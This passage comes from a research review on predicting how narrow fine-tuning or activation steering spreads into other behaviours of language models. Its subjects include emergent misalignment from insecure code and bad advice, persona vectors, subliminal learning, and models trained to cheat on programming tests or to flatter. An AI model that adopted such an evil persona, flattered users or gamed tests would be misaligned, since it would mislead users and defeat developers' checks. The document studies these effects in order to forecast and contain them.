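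Distance could also be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is, since a request for advice leaves more room for harm than a request to fix grammar. In the three advice datasets, more open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Insecure code didn't show this pattern, so the models trained on it provide the clearest evidence. Four of them averaged −0.745 on all 2,000 prompts, including those the team had filtered out of the main test.

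### The same content in another format

Insecure code and bad advice differ in format as well as content. To separate format from content, Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in a different format with the same content. They turned bad medical advice into programming tasks, so that a false claim about who may donate blood became a rule inside a function. They also made programming tasks from a dataset of unpopular tastes, in which the assistant says, for example, that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. They turned insecure code into conversational advice about programming.

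The code versions caused less misalignment than the conversational ones, by an average of 52.5%. This is presumably a relative drop, so about half of the misalignment would have remained. The weak effect of insecure code therefore seems to come partly from its format.

However, rewriting the data as code may also have made it weaker evidence that the assistant is malicious. A person who receives false medical advice may act on it, while a wrong rule in a function harms nobody until someone runs it.

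### One direction or several

If one hub caused all misalignment, we would expect different kinds of harmful training to change a model along the same internal direction. Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported something close to this. They extracted a direction from each misaligned model by comparing average activations, and most pairs of directions from different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8.

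Li and colleagues found that this agreement depends on format. In Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion weights, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B, the directions from medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as code had a cosine of only 0.46.

The difference between these directions was even clearer when the team removed them from a model's activations. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction extracted from this model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the one extracted from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. Developers therefore can't assume that one direction works for every dataset.

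This result comes from one model. Zhang and colleagues point out that models trained on insecure code also give more code-like answers to unrelated questions, so the insecure-code direction, which is taken from those answers, may mix harmfulness with programming.

Other evidence suggests that different harmful datasets have a lot in common. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025) found that different harmful tasks changed a model's weights in very similar ways. Models with weights partway between those of two misaligned models were also harmful. The toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found at OpenAI also suggests this overlap.

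Both sets of results could be right if the shared part has several dimensions. For example, two arrows on the same sheet of paper can still be at right angles, in which case their cosine similarity is zero.

### Does a persona have to appear everywhere?

Li and colleagues also argue against the persona account. They reason that a model that had become generally evil would be evil on every topic, so a topic's distance from the training data wouldn't matter. To test this, they compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models, prompted with either a system instruction to be evil or eight examples of evil answers. The table shows the correlation between distance and evilness across all 2,000 prompts.

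| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 | −0.745 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 | −0.082 |
| Eight evil examples | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 | +0.429 |

Only fine-tuning produced a strong negative correlation in every model. But the average of −0.082 for the evil system prompt combines large positive and negative values. In Olmo, the prompt explicitly told the model to play a character and produced the same pattern as fine-tuning, so the pattern can't rule out a persona, at least in that model.

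The best reply to the argument is that a persona doesn't have to appear everywhere. With an evil system prompt, the model is told to play the character before every question. After fine-tuning there is no such instruction, so the model may have to infer from the question whether the new character fits. A question that resembles the training data is better evidence that it does, so distance from the training data would predict where the character appears. Anyone who makes this reply has to give up the idea of a complete switch to an evil persona, which Li and colleagues' results do count against.

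Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, provide some support for the idea that personas can be tied to a context. They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training under a prompt close to the default should change the default persona and so affect behaviour in many contexts, while the effects of training under a more distant prompt should mostly stay in that prompt's context.

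The researchers fine-tuned two small models to show four behaviours under 15 system prompts, making one fine-tuned model for each combination, 120 in all. The behaviours included mentioning goblins and cheating on programming tests. To measure how far each behaviour stayed confined to its training prompt, they subtracted its average rate under other system prompts from its rate under the training prompt. A model that mentions goblins in 60% of its answers under the training prompt and an average of 10% under the others would score 50 points.

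Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues averaged each model's activations over 10,000 web texts under each system prompt. They then measured how far each prompt's average was from the average without a system prompt, which represents the default persona. The further a training prompt was from the default, the more narrowly the behaviour spread, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They caution that distance predicts which training prompts will cause wider spread, but not how far a given behaviour will spread.

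They also deliberately reduced the distance. They first trained a model to respond to web texts under a prompt describing a playful mentor as it would without a system prompt. They then trained it to cheat on programming tests under the mentor prompt. Cheating was 18.5 points more common under the mentor prompt than elsewhere when they skipped the first step, but this difference disappeared when they included it.

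Distance alone might explain these results too. If the default context lies near the middle of the others, anything a model learns there is close to all of them, with or without a shared persona. The two teams may be describing much the same geometry in different terms.

The finding led to a practical method for containing a behaviour. Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty for changing the answers a model gives without a system prompt. With this penalty, they trained Qwen3-4B to cheat under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." It cheated 74% of the time under that prompt and 11% under others. Without the penalty, it cheated about 69% of the time under all of them.

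### Predicting the answer to a particular question

Distance barely predicts evilness when the topic stays the same and only the wording changes. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the eight original emergent misalignment questions. This barely affected the meaning, but evilness differed between versions of the same question by an average spread of 51 to 74 points in four fine-tuned models. In the three models where they tried to predict this variation, its correlation with distance was only −0.06 to −0.12.

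A direction fitted to the results did better. The team took the original model's activations for the 822 prompts, subtracted the centre of the training data, and used regression to find the direction that best predicted evilness after fine-tuning. A prompt's position along this direction correlated at 0.53 to 0.75 with the effect of added tokens and at 0.33 to 0.42 with the effect of paraphrasing. Because the regression needs scores from the fine-tuned model, it can forecast answers to new questions but not the result of a future training run.

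The regression that Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026 has the same limitation. They described each question by the original model's activations along 150 random directions and fitted these to harmlessness scores measured after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points out of 100, compared with 24 to 27 for always guessing the average.

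Averaging over bins didn't raise these figures, because they are for single questions, though each score is an average over 50 or 100 answers to the same question. Activations from the raw text predictor worked about as well as those from the finished assistant, so much of what makes a question risky seems to be present before a model becomes an assistant. All three experiments used Qwen models with 32 billion weights, so the result may not hold for other models.

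Persona vectors don't need scores from a fine-tuned model, because the direction is chosen in advance. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations under an evil system prompt with those under a kind one, and used the difference as a direction for evil. Projecting an activation onto this direction gives a number for how far it lies towards evil. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along such directions, and that the shifts can predict changes in behaviour. Projecting the training answers onto the same directions before fine-tuning would give a forecast of those changes.

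### A line from one topic to another

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a simple formula that relates how often a behaviour occurs on the training topic to how often it occurs on another. It uses the probit, which converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. In these units, the relation is roughly a straight line:

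probit(rate on the other topic) ≈ intercept + slope × probit(rate on the training topic)

In a made-up example, the line has an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.6. If fine-tuning makes 84% of a model's medical answers unsafe, which converts to 1 on the line's scale, the line gives −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.1 for another topic, such as home repairs. That converts back to about 54% unsafe answers. If only 50% of the medical answers are unsafe, which converts to 0, the line gives −0.5, or about 31% unsafe answers on the other topic.

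The team fine-tuned five models, each with 7 to 14 billion weights, to give either unsafe advice or excessive flattery. For unsafe advice, they trained the models on medicine or extreme sports and tested them on those topics and on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. They repeated the training with many settings and plotted each run as a point. For each pair of topics, the points from all five models fell close to one line. The line from medicine to home repairs explained 97% of the variation.

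In a harder test, they fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the fifth model's own average, and negative for worse ones. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. It was negative in seven of the 50 tests for unsafe advice and in none of the 40 for flattery. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, so R² was probably higher for flattery because its rates varied more, not because the predictions were more precise.

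The fit is also close partly because the settings varied so widely. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, varied by a factor of a million, so some runs would hardly have changed the model and others would have changed it drastically. This makes the rates on any two topics rise together. Developers who compare only runs with sensible settings would probably see a looser fit.

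To use the line for a forecast, a developer also has to fine-tune the model and measure its behaviour on the training topic, so the training data alone is not enough. The developer also needs a line already fitted for that pair of topics on other models. The method could still save the developer from testing every topic after every run.

Models trained to flatter people about legal questions did so about as often on finance, security and sport. This is the closest evidence on whether flattery about poems would spread to business plans, and it suggests that it would. However, in the team's sample training questions on both law and medicine, users give their name and state a mistaken belief. If the test questions share this format, it may explain much of the transfer.

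The team defined "unsafe" broadly. Their judge labelled 25.4% of a large sample of answers unsafe, but only 4.3% counted as misaligned under the criteria from the original emergent misalignment study. The straight-line relation held under both standards, so it doesn't seem to depend on how strict the standard is.

### Training only the last layers

Most changes to the training settings moved models along the line without changing the line. For Qwen2.5-14B, varying the size of the low-rank adapter or the strength of weight decay, which discourages large weights, changed the slope by at most 0.13. Developers adjusting these settings could reduce unsafe advice on other topics only by making the model learn less on the training topic.

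Restricting training to three neighbouring layers had a larger effect. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope on all ten pairs of topics than training the first three. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three.

A lower slope can reduce or increase the unsafe advice forecast on other topics, depending on the rate on the training topic. In the invented example, changing the slope from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the forecast from 54% to 42% when the training-topic rate is 84%, but raises it from 14% to 21% when that rate is 16%.

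Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of runs with nearly equal rates of unsafe answers on the training topic. Training the last layers instead of the first lowered the rate on other topics by a median of only 2 percentage points. When both runs gave unsafe answers to at least half of the questions on the training topic, the median reduction was 28 points. Training the last layers could therefore help a developer who wants a model to learn a behaviour thoroughly but keep it to one topic.

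The method made little difference for flattery, which spread equally well from early and late layers. But it worked for an ordinary reading-comprehension task, where later layers again gave lower slopes, so the effect isn't specific to harmful behaviour. Nobody knows what causes it. Steering a model towards unsafe answers, instead of training it, worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

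### Why similar inputs change together

A very small model shows why training on one input can change the output for another. Suppose a model multiplies each of two input numbers by its own weight and adds the results. The smallest change to the weights that raises the output for (1, 0) by 1 is to add 1 to the first weight. This also raises the output for (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6, but doesn't affect the output for (0, 1). The more an input overlaps with the training example, the more its output changes.

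In a language model, the overlap that matters is between gradients. The gradient for an input lists how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that overlap makes some side effects unavoidable when fine-tuning uses few examples and changes the weights only a little. By spillover they mean the average squared change in the model's outputs on other inputs, whatever trait it affects. In simplified form, their result is

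spillover ≥ c × (γ × r / σ)²

Here r is the model's initial error on the training examples, σ is the strongest effect that a small weight change can have on its outputs for those examples, and c is a constant. γ, which measures the overlap, is the weakest effect on other inputs from a weight change of fixed size in any direction that the training examples make available. Halving γ cuts the guaranteed spillover to a quarter. More training examples make more directions available, so γ tends to shrink and the guarantee becomes less informative. It may be almost uninformative for the 6,000 examples of insecure code.

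The team tested the theory only on small artificial models. Penalising weight changes made the weights move less, but a lot of spillover remained where the overlap was high. This resembles Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that weight decay barely changed the slope.

Straight-line distance between inputs could be misleading in these tests. When the team moved the test inputs further from the training examples by increasing their spread, spillover grew. Li and colleagues' results can still be right, because cosine distance ignores length. In the two-weight model, (0.6, 0.8) and (6, 8) have the same cosine with (1, 0), but (6, 8) is much further away and its output rises by 6 instead of 0.6. Something similar may explain why straight-line distance failed for Gemma, where prompts with longer activations drew more harmful answers.

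Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in full-sized language models. The more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted the two. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how closely the shifts matched, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions.

Individual features can overlap as well. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Strengthening one feature then slightly strengthens others that point in similar directions. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to harmful fine-tuning. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi's team compared training data with a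 harmful direction in the model and confirmed that shared geometry pushes the model's answers in that direction.

Superposition could limit what human word associations can predict. Some features may overlap only because the model has too few dimensions to keep them apart, even though people wouldn't connect their meanings. A forecaster would have to look inside the model to find these overlaps.

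### From topics to traits

These methods predict where one behaviour will appear, but not which other traits will change. In terms of the spillover matrix, they divide a diagonal cell into topics and leave the other cells blank. If a model learns to flatter people about their poems, distance might predict that its answers about novels will change more than its answers about tax. But the ranking of topics would be the same if the model had learned honesty or power-seeking instead, because the calculation doesn't involve the trait.

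Persona vectors are a partial exception, because a forecaster could make one for every trait and project the same training data onto each. This might not rank the traits correctly, since Hunter and colleagues found that training a model on even opposing traits shifted its activations in similar directions.

Distance could also skew a test of an association network, because researchers usually measure each trait with its own set of questions. If the honesty questions resemble the flattery training prompts more than the power-seeking questions do, honesty may change more than power-seeking for that reason alone. The average distance between one trait's training prompts and another trait's test questions would therefore be a useful baseline alongside drift. Calculating it only requires running the original model on both sets of prompts.

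## Side effects that run in only one direction

Many methods for forecasting spillover start from the similarity between two traits, which is the same whichever trait a developer trains. But the side effects can differ a lot depending on which one is trained. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models on sample answers, the effect of training one trait on another poorly predicted the reverse effect, though it predicted it better with reinforcement learning. For instance, training for spitefulness changed the models' reasoning style far more than training on reasoning style changed spitefulness.

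The most detailed evidence on this comes from activation steering, which adds one direction to a model's activations as it generates text. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered models towards dozens of behaviours, one at a time, and measured the effect on all the others. Their results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, which changes the weights and can alter the model in many directions at once.

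### The steering effect matrix

Most of the 67 behaviours concern how an assistant does its job, such as using analogies, asking clarifying questions, showing empathy or refusing borderline requests. The team looked for a direction for each behaviour in three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote about 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour, with one prompt bringing out the behaviour and the other suppressing it, and averaged the differences in activations. They kept a direction only if steering along it reliably changed the intended behaviour, which left 47 to 52 directions per model. All 67 behaviours could still appear as side effects.

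Each cell of the matrix comes from four steps:

1. Steer the model along one direction at five evenly spaced strengths, and sample four answers at each strength. Do this for 96 prompts, which include coding tasks, upset customers and borderline-harmful requests.
2. Have an LLM judge score every answer on all 67 behaviours, on a scale from 1 to 4.
3. For each prompt, fit a straight line that relates the score for one behaviour to the steering strength.
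4. Average the 96 slopes and multiply by the width of the range of strengths.

If steering a model from least to most thorough raises its average score for disclosing uncertainty from 1.8 to 2.2, the matrix cell for thoroughness and uncertainty is +0.4. Filling the whole matrix takes about 128,000 answers per model.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant effect, depending on the model. A typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B came from steering the model to explain its policies clearly, which raised its score for showing initiative by 1.09 points.

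The matrices were fairly repeatable, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 between versions built from different halves of the prompts. It is less certain that people would give the same scores as the judge. One researcher, who had not seen the judge's scores, corrected and approved ratings drafted by a language model. These ratings met the team's standard for agreement with the judge on only four of 15 behaviours.

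A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. It ranges from detailed answers that offer examples and next steps to short ones. This pattern is a hub, as the toxic persona would be, but it is unrelated to evil. Still, around half of the significant effects came mostly from something other than this pattern.

### Opposite signs

On Gemma-3-4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering for disclosure of uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with a significant effect in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). Nearly all of these reversals held up when the team retested each pair.

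If A raises B while B lowers A, any similarity score must get one of the two signs wrong. Ong and colleagues conclude that this fundamentally limits forecasts based on similarity.

Even with this limit, a symmetric forecast could get most signs right. If 26% of pairs have opposite signs, it could get both signs right in the other 74% and one of two right in the rest, for a total of 87%. With 18%, the maximum is 91%. Actual similarity scores did far worse than a perfect symmetric forecast. The plain cosine between steering directions explained 19% of the variation in Qwen's side effects, 6% in the smaller Gemma model and 1% in the larger one. Choosing the best of several kinds of similarity for each model raised the highest of these figures to 23%, but that choice required the measured matrix. Most of the failure must therefore have causes other than asymmetry.

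The failure also affects a common safety check, in which developers compare a steering direction with the direction for refusing requests and take a low cosine as a sign that steering won't affect refusals. In these models, the cosine had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. Cosines did better when Kozlowski and colleagues moved single words along scales of meaning, but a judge's score for a whole answer depends on much more than one word's position.

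Even a single hub can give two behaviours opposite effects on each other, because how far a behaviour moves the hub (a) is separate from how strongly it responds to the hub (b). Suppose the hub is elaboration, and thoroughness has a = 2 and b = 0.3. Disclosing uncertainty has a = −1, because the model hedges instead of explaining, and b = 0.1, because longer answers leave more room for caveats. Thoroughness raises disclosure by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 points, while disclosure lowers thoroughness by 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 points. These numbers are invented, but the elaboration pattern in the real matrices is strong enough that some reversals may arise this way.

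### Following a direction through the layers

Ong and colleagues' alternative treats the behaviour they steer differently from the behaviours they measure. They build the forecast from ordinary answers, without steering the model:

1. Collect 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers from the model, with the judge's scores. Record the activations at the layer where steering would act and at a layer four or five further on.
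2. Fit a table of weights, W, that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
3. For each behaviour, fit a probe, r, that predicts the judge's score from the later activations.
4. Multiply the steering direction v by W to estimate how it will look at the later layer, then apply the probe for the behaviour of interest.

The forecast for the effect of A on B is

forecast(A→B) = (W v_A) · r_B

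where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Reversing the roles gives (W v_B) · r_A, which uses a different direction and a different probe, so the two forecasts can differ in both size and sign.

In a simple example with two-dimensional activations, the steering directions for thoroughness and uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine is 0, so similarity predicts that neither trait affects the other. If W turns these directions into (1, 0.5) and (−0.4, 1), and the thoroughness probe measures the first number and the uncertainty probe the second, the forecast is that steering toward thoroughness raises uncertainty by 0.5, while steering toward uncertainty lowers thoroughness by 0.4.

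To test the method, the team forecast the side effects of each steering direction without using that direction's measured effects. They scored only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect reliably. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between a direction's forecast and measured side effects.

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
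| Similarity of the behaviours' written descriptions | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Cosine between steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Drift | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Propagation through the layers | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The propagation method does better than drift in this table, but drift did slightly better on Gemma-3-4B when the team scored all 67 behaviours. Drift was also better at finding the largest effects. Of the five behaviours it ranked highest for each steering direction, 42% to 54% were among the most strongly affected, compared with 25% to 34% for propagation. The size of a change depends mostly on the behaviour itself, while its sign depends on the pair.

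The team therefore checked the sign separately, in the tenth of cells where the propagation method predicted the largest effects. The method got 68% to 78% of these signs right, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine got 66% to 75% right in its own top tenth of cells. A direct comparison found no statistically clear difference between the two methods, so there is little evidence so far that propagation predicts signs better, even though it can represent opposite ones. Its advantages are that it ranks effects better than cosine and covers behaviours that have no usable steering direction.

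The probes seem to be the weak point. When the team steered the models and gave the probes the real activations, the rankings improved on Gemma-3-12B but not on the other two models. Probes learn to recognise a behaviour from activations on ordinary text, and steered activations may look different.

### From steering to training

To apply the method to fine-tuning, a forecaster would need a direction that represents the training. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a single direction is sometimes enough. In these experiments, researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it write number sequences. They remove any reference to cats from the sequences and train a student, a copy of the same original model, on them. The student often comes to prefer cats too.

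Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mostly learns one steering direction, which closely matches the direction in which the instruction to love cats had shifted the teacher. Adding this direction to the original model produced the preference for cats without any training, and undoing the shift along it in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

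They also used steering to predict the effects of training. For each of 16 animals, they measured how often the teacher's direction made Qwen2.5-7B name the animal as its favourite, then trained a student on the teacher's numbers. The effects of steering and training had a correlation of 0.75. Neither had an effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

This link between steering and training may be unusually strong because the teacher differed from the student only by a short instruction. Human-written training answers differ from a model's own in many ways. Subliminal learning also worked only with low-rank adapters, and students with all their weights trained copied steering directions less consistently.

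*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) offers some evidence from more harmful training data. It fine-tuned models on evil or flattering answers while steering them along a direction for evil or for flattery, to try to stop them learning those traits. Before training, the researchers calculated the cosine between a trait's direction and the gradient, the change that training would push for. This cosine predicted whether steering with one trait's direction would protect against the other trait. So a cosine can be useful when it compares the right things, in this case a direction and a gradient, and its value can differ depending on which trait is in the training data. Two traits are too few to show how widely this works.

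### Preferences carried by number sequences

Subliminal learning also makes it possible to measure spillover between many traits with training data that mentions none of them. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained one student for each of 30 favourite colours and measured its preference for all 30. They did the same for cities, animals and trees. Each cell of the resulting 30 × 30 matrix is

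effect(A→B) = average of ln(probability of answering B after training / probability before)

over ten questions such as "What's your favorite color?" If the probability of "green" doubles after training on numbers from an emerald-loving teacher, the cell is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

In one experiment, the teacher that favoured emerald raised the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Across 900 training runs with five models and several kinds of training data, the student's largest gain was for something other than the teacher's favourite in 75.3% of cases, often something closely related to it. For example, a teacher that favoured vermilion multiplied the student's probability of "red" by about 54,000 and that of "vermilion" by only 1.2. But a large gain can start from a tiny probability, and this student's most likely answer among the 30 colours was scarlet (83%), followed by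 red (17%).

Zhao and Zhong compared six possible predictors with the matrices for Qwen2.5-7B. They first subtracted the averages for each row and column, which removes drift. Three of the predictors did well:

- **Similar changes to the numbers.** This compares how instructions to love A and to love B change the probabilities of the numbers the model writes. It correlated at 0.28 to 0.72 with the matrix, depending on the kind of trait and training.
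- **Steering.** This adds the direction for the instruction to love A to the untrained model and measures the change in the probability of answering B. It correlated at 0.35 to 0.81.
- **Cosine with a separate target direction.** This compares the direction for the instruction to love A with another direction, optimised to make the model answer B. It correlated at 0.28 to 0.81.

The other three relied on the particular numbers most closely tied to each answer, and none had a correlation above 0.44. The correlations for all six include the cells where A and B are the same, which are easier to predict. For colours, leaving those cells out lowered the correlation from 0.80 to 0.74 for steering and from 0.63 to 0.50 for number changes.

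The comparison of number changes is symmetric, so it can't explain why an effect is stronger in one direction. The other two measures can differ by direction because, like the propagation method, they represent A by what it does to the model and B by how the model expresses it. But the symmetric measure sometimes scored nearly as well. For cities, in its best setting, it scored 0.72 against 0.76 for steering. Much of the structure in these matrices is probably symmetric, such as the tendency of reds to raise other reds.

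The links between particular colours took time to appear. After 43 of 471 training steps, nearly every student had changed in the same way, with "blue", the original model's usual answer, becoming less likely for 29 of the 30 teachers. The effects became more specific later, and the steering correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.74. If other kinds of fine-tuning develop similarly, a short training run will show mostly drift, and an association network will appear less accurate than it would after longer training.

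Different models shared the broad groups but few of the exact links. Typical correlations between models were 0.46 to 0.72 for effects averaged within and between groups, such as reds and greens, but only 0.13 to 0.32 for individual pairs. A network built from people's answers gives the same forecast for every model, so it could predict only what the models share. Each cell comes from a single training run, so some of the difference between models is presumably noise.

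These matrices would be a convenient first test for free-association norms, because words such as "emerald" and "green" need no translation into trait descriptions and many of them are probably already cues in the norms. People are also likely to answer "emerald" with "green" much more often than "green" with "emerald", so the norms could be used to predict clearly which effect is stronger. A correct prediction would support the method for preferences, but not necessarily for traits such as honesty.

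### Side effects of style prompts

Reversals also appear when a developer only asks a model for a style. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 13 adjectives that researchers often use in instructions to chatbots, including "friendly", "expert" and "curious". They asked eight models to adopt one of these styles, then had a judge compare each answer with a neutral answer of about the same length. If the judge picks the friendly answer as more professional less than half the time, the instruction to be friendly has made the model seem less professional.

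This happened in six of the eight models in everyday conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the friendly answer won on professionalism in only 37.6% of 500 comparisons. According to a model that measures similarity of meaning, "friendly" and "professional" are closer than the average pair on the list, so similarity would have predicted an increase in professionalism. Across all the models, the similarity of the adjectives explained only 12.9% of the variation in win rates on average.

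Cho and colleagues describe two reversals that recurred across models. In everyday conversation, asking models for helpful answers made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing answers made them less helpful. In practical tasks, asking for expert answers made them seem more curious, but asking for curious answers made them seem less expert. The team suggests that each adjective brings several habits with it. For example, a helpful answer may end with a friendly offer of further help, while an outgoing one may use its limited words on small talk.

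The fixed length may sharpen such trade-offs, since every added pleasantry displaces something else. The judge also had to pick a winner even when it found no difference. A second judge agreed with the first on only 76% of individual comparisons, but their win rates correlated at 0.98, so the averages don't depend much on the choice of judge.

Asking for both styles, by adding "but professional" or a similar phrase, corrected the side effect in 14 of 16 test cases but lowered the win rate for the original style by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Hunter and colleagues found that system prompts can predict the side effects of fine-tuning, so some of these trade-offs may also appear after training.

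### Directed and signed links

Unlike a similarity measure, an association network can have a stronger link from "helpful" to "outgoing" than from "outgoing" to "helpful". Unequal strengths are enough if training on either trait increases the other by a different amount. To represent an increase in one direction and a decrease in the other, the network also needs signed links, because free-association scores are never negative.

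Adding signs from pleasantness ratings or personality correlations would not help, because each method gives a pair of traits only one sign. For a pair such as helpful and outgoing, that sign could be right for at most one direction.

A random walk can do better, even if each pair of words has only one sign. The association strengths in the example below are invented, and a negative sign marks words that exclude each other.

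| Pair | Strength, first → second | Strength, second → first | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, unsure | 0.10 | 0.01 | + |
| Thorough, confident | 0.10 | 0.20 | + |
| Confident, unsure | 0.10 | 0.30 | − |

With α = 0.75, and counting only paths of one or two steps, the scores are

- thorough → unsure: 0.75 × 0.10 − 0.75² × 0.10 × 0.10 ≈ +0.069
- unsure → thorough: 0.75 × 0.01 − 0.75² × 0.30 × 0.20 ≈ −0.026

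The direct link decides the first score. In the second, the direct link is weak, and the path through "confident" outweighs it. Directed strengths and signs can therefore produce the kind of reversal Ong and colleagues measured. Both are needed, because the two scores would be equal if the strengths were the same in both directions, and both would be positive without signs.

One sign per pair will still fail where the direct link dominates in both directions. Researchers could instead ask volunteers about each direction, for example whether people who try to be more outgoing come across as more or less helpful, and then the reverse. For 24 traits this takes 552 questions, twice as many as asking about each pair once. These questions would also be closer to what fine-tuning does, because they are about the effect of changing a trait rather than which traits occur together.

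A forecaster who already has a spillover matrix for other traits could avoid the problem of signs. In Ong and colleagues' test, the most accurate forecast was a copy of the measured side effects of the behaviour with the most similar steering direction. Cosine similarity was good at identifying steering directions with similar effects, even though it was poor at predicting which behaviours would change. Word associations might be useful in the same way. If a developer has measured the side effects of training for flattery, and people associate "warm" more strongly with "flattering" than with any other trained trait, the forecast for warmth training would be the flattery row of the matrix, including its signs and asymmetries.
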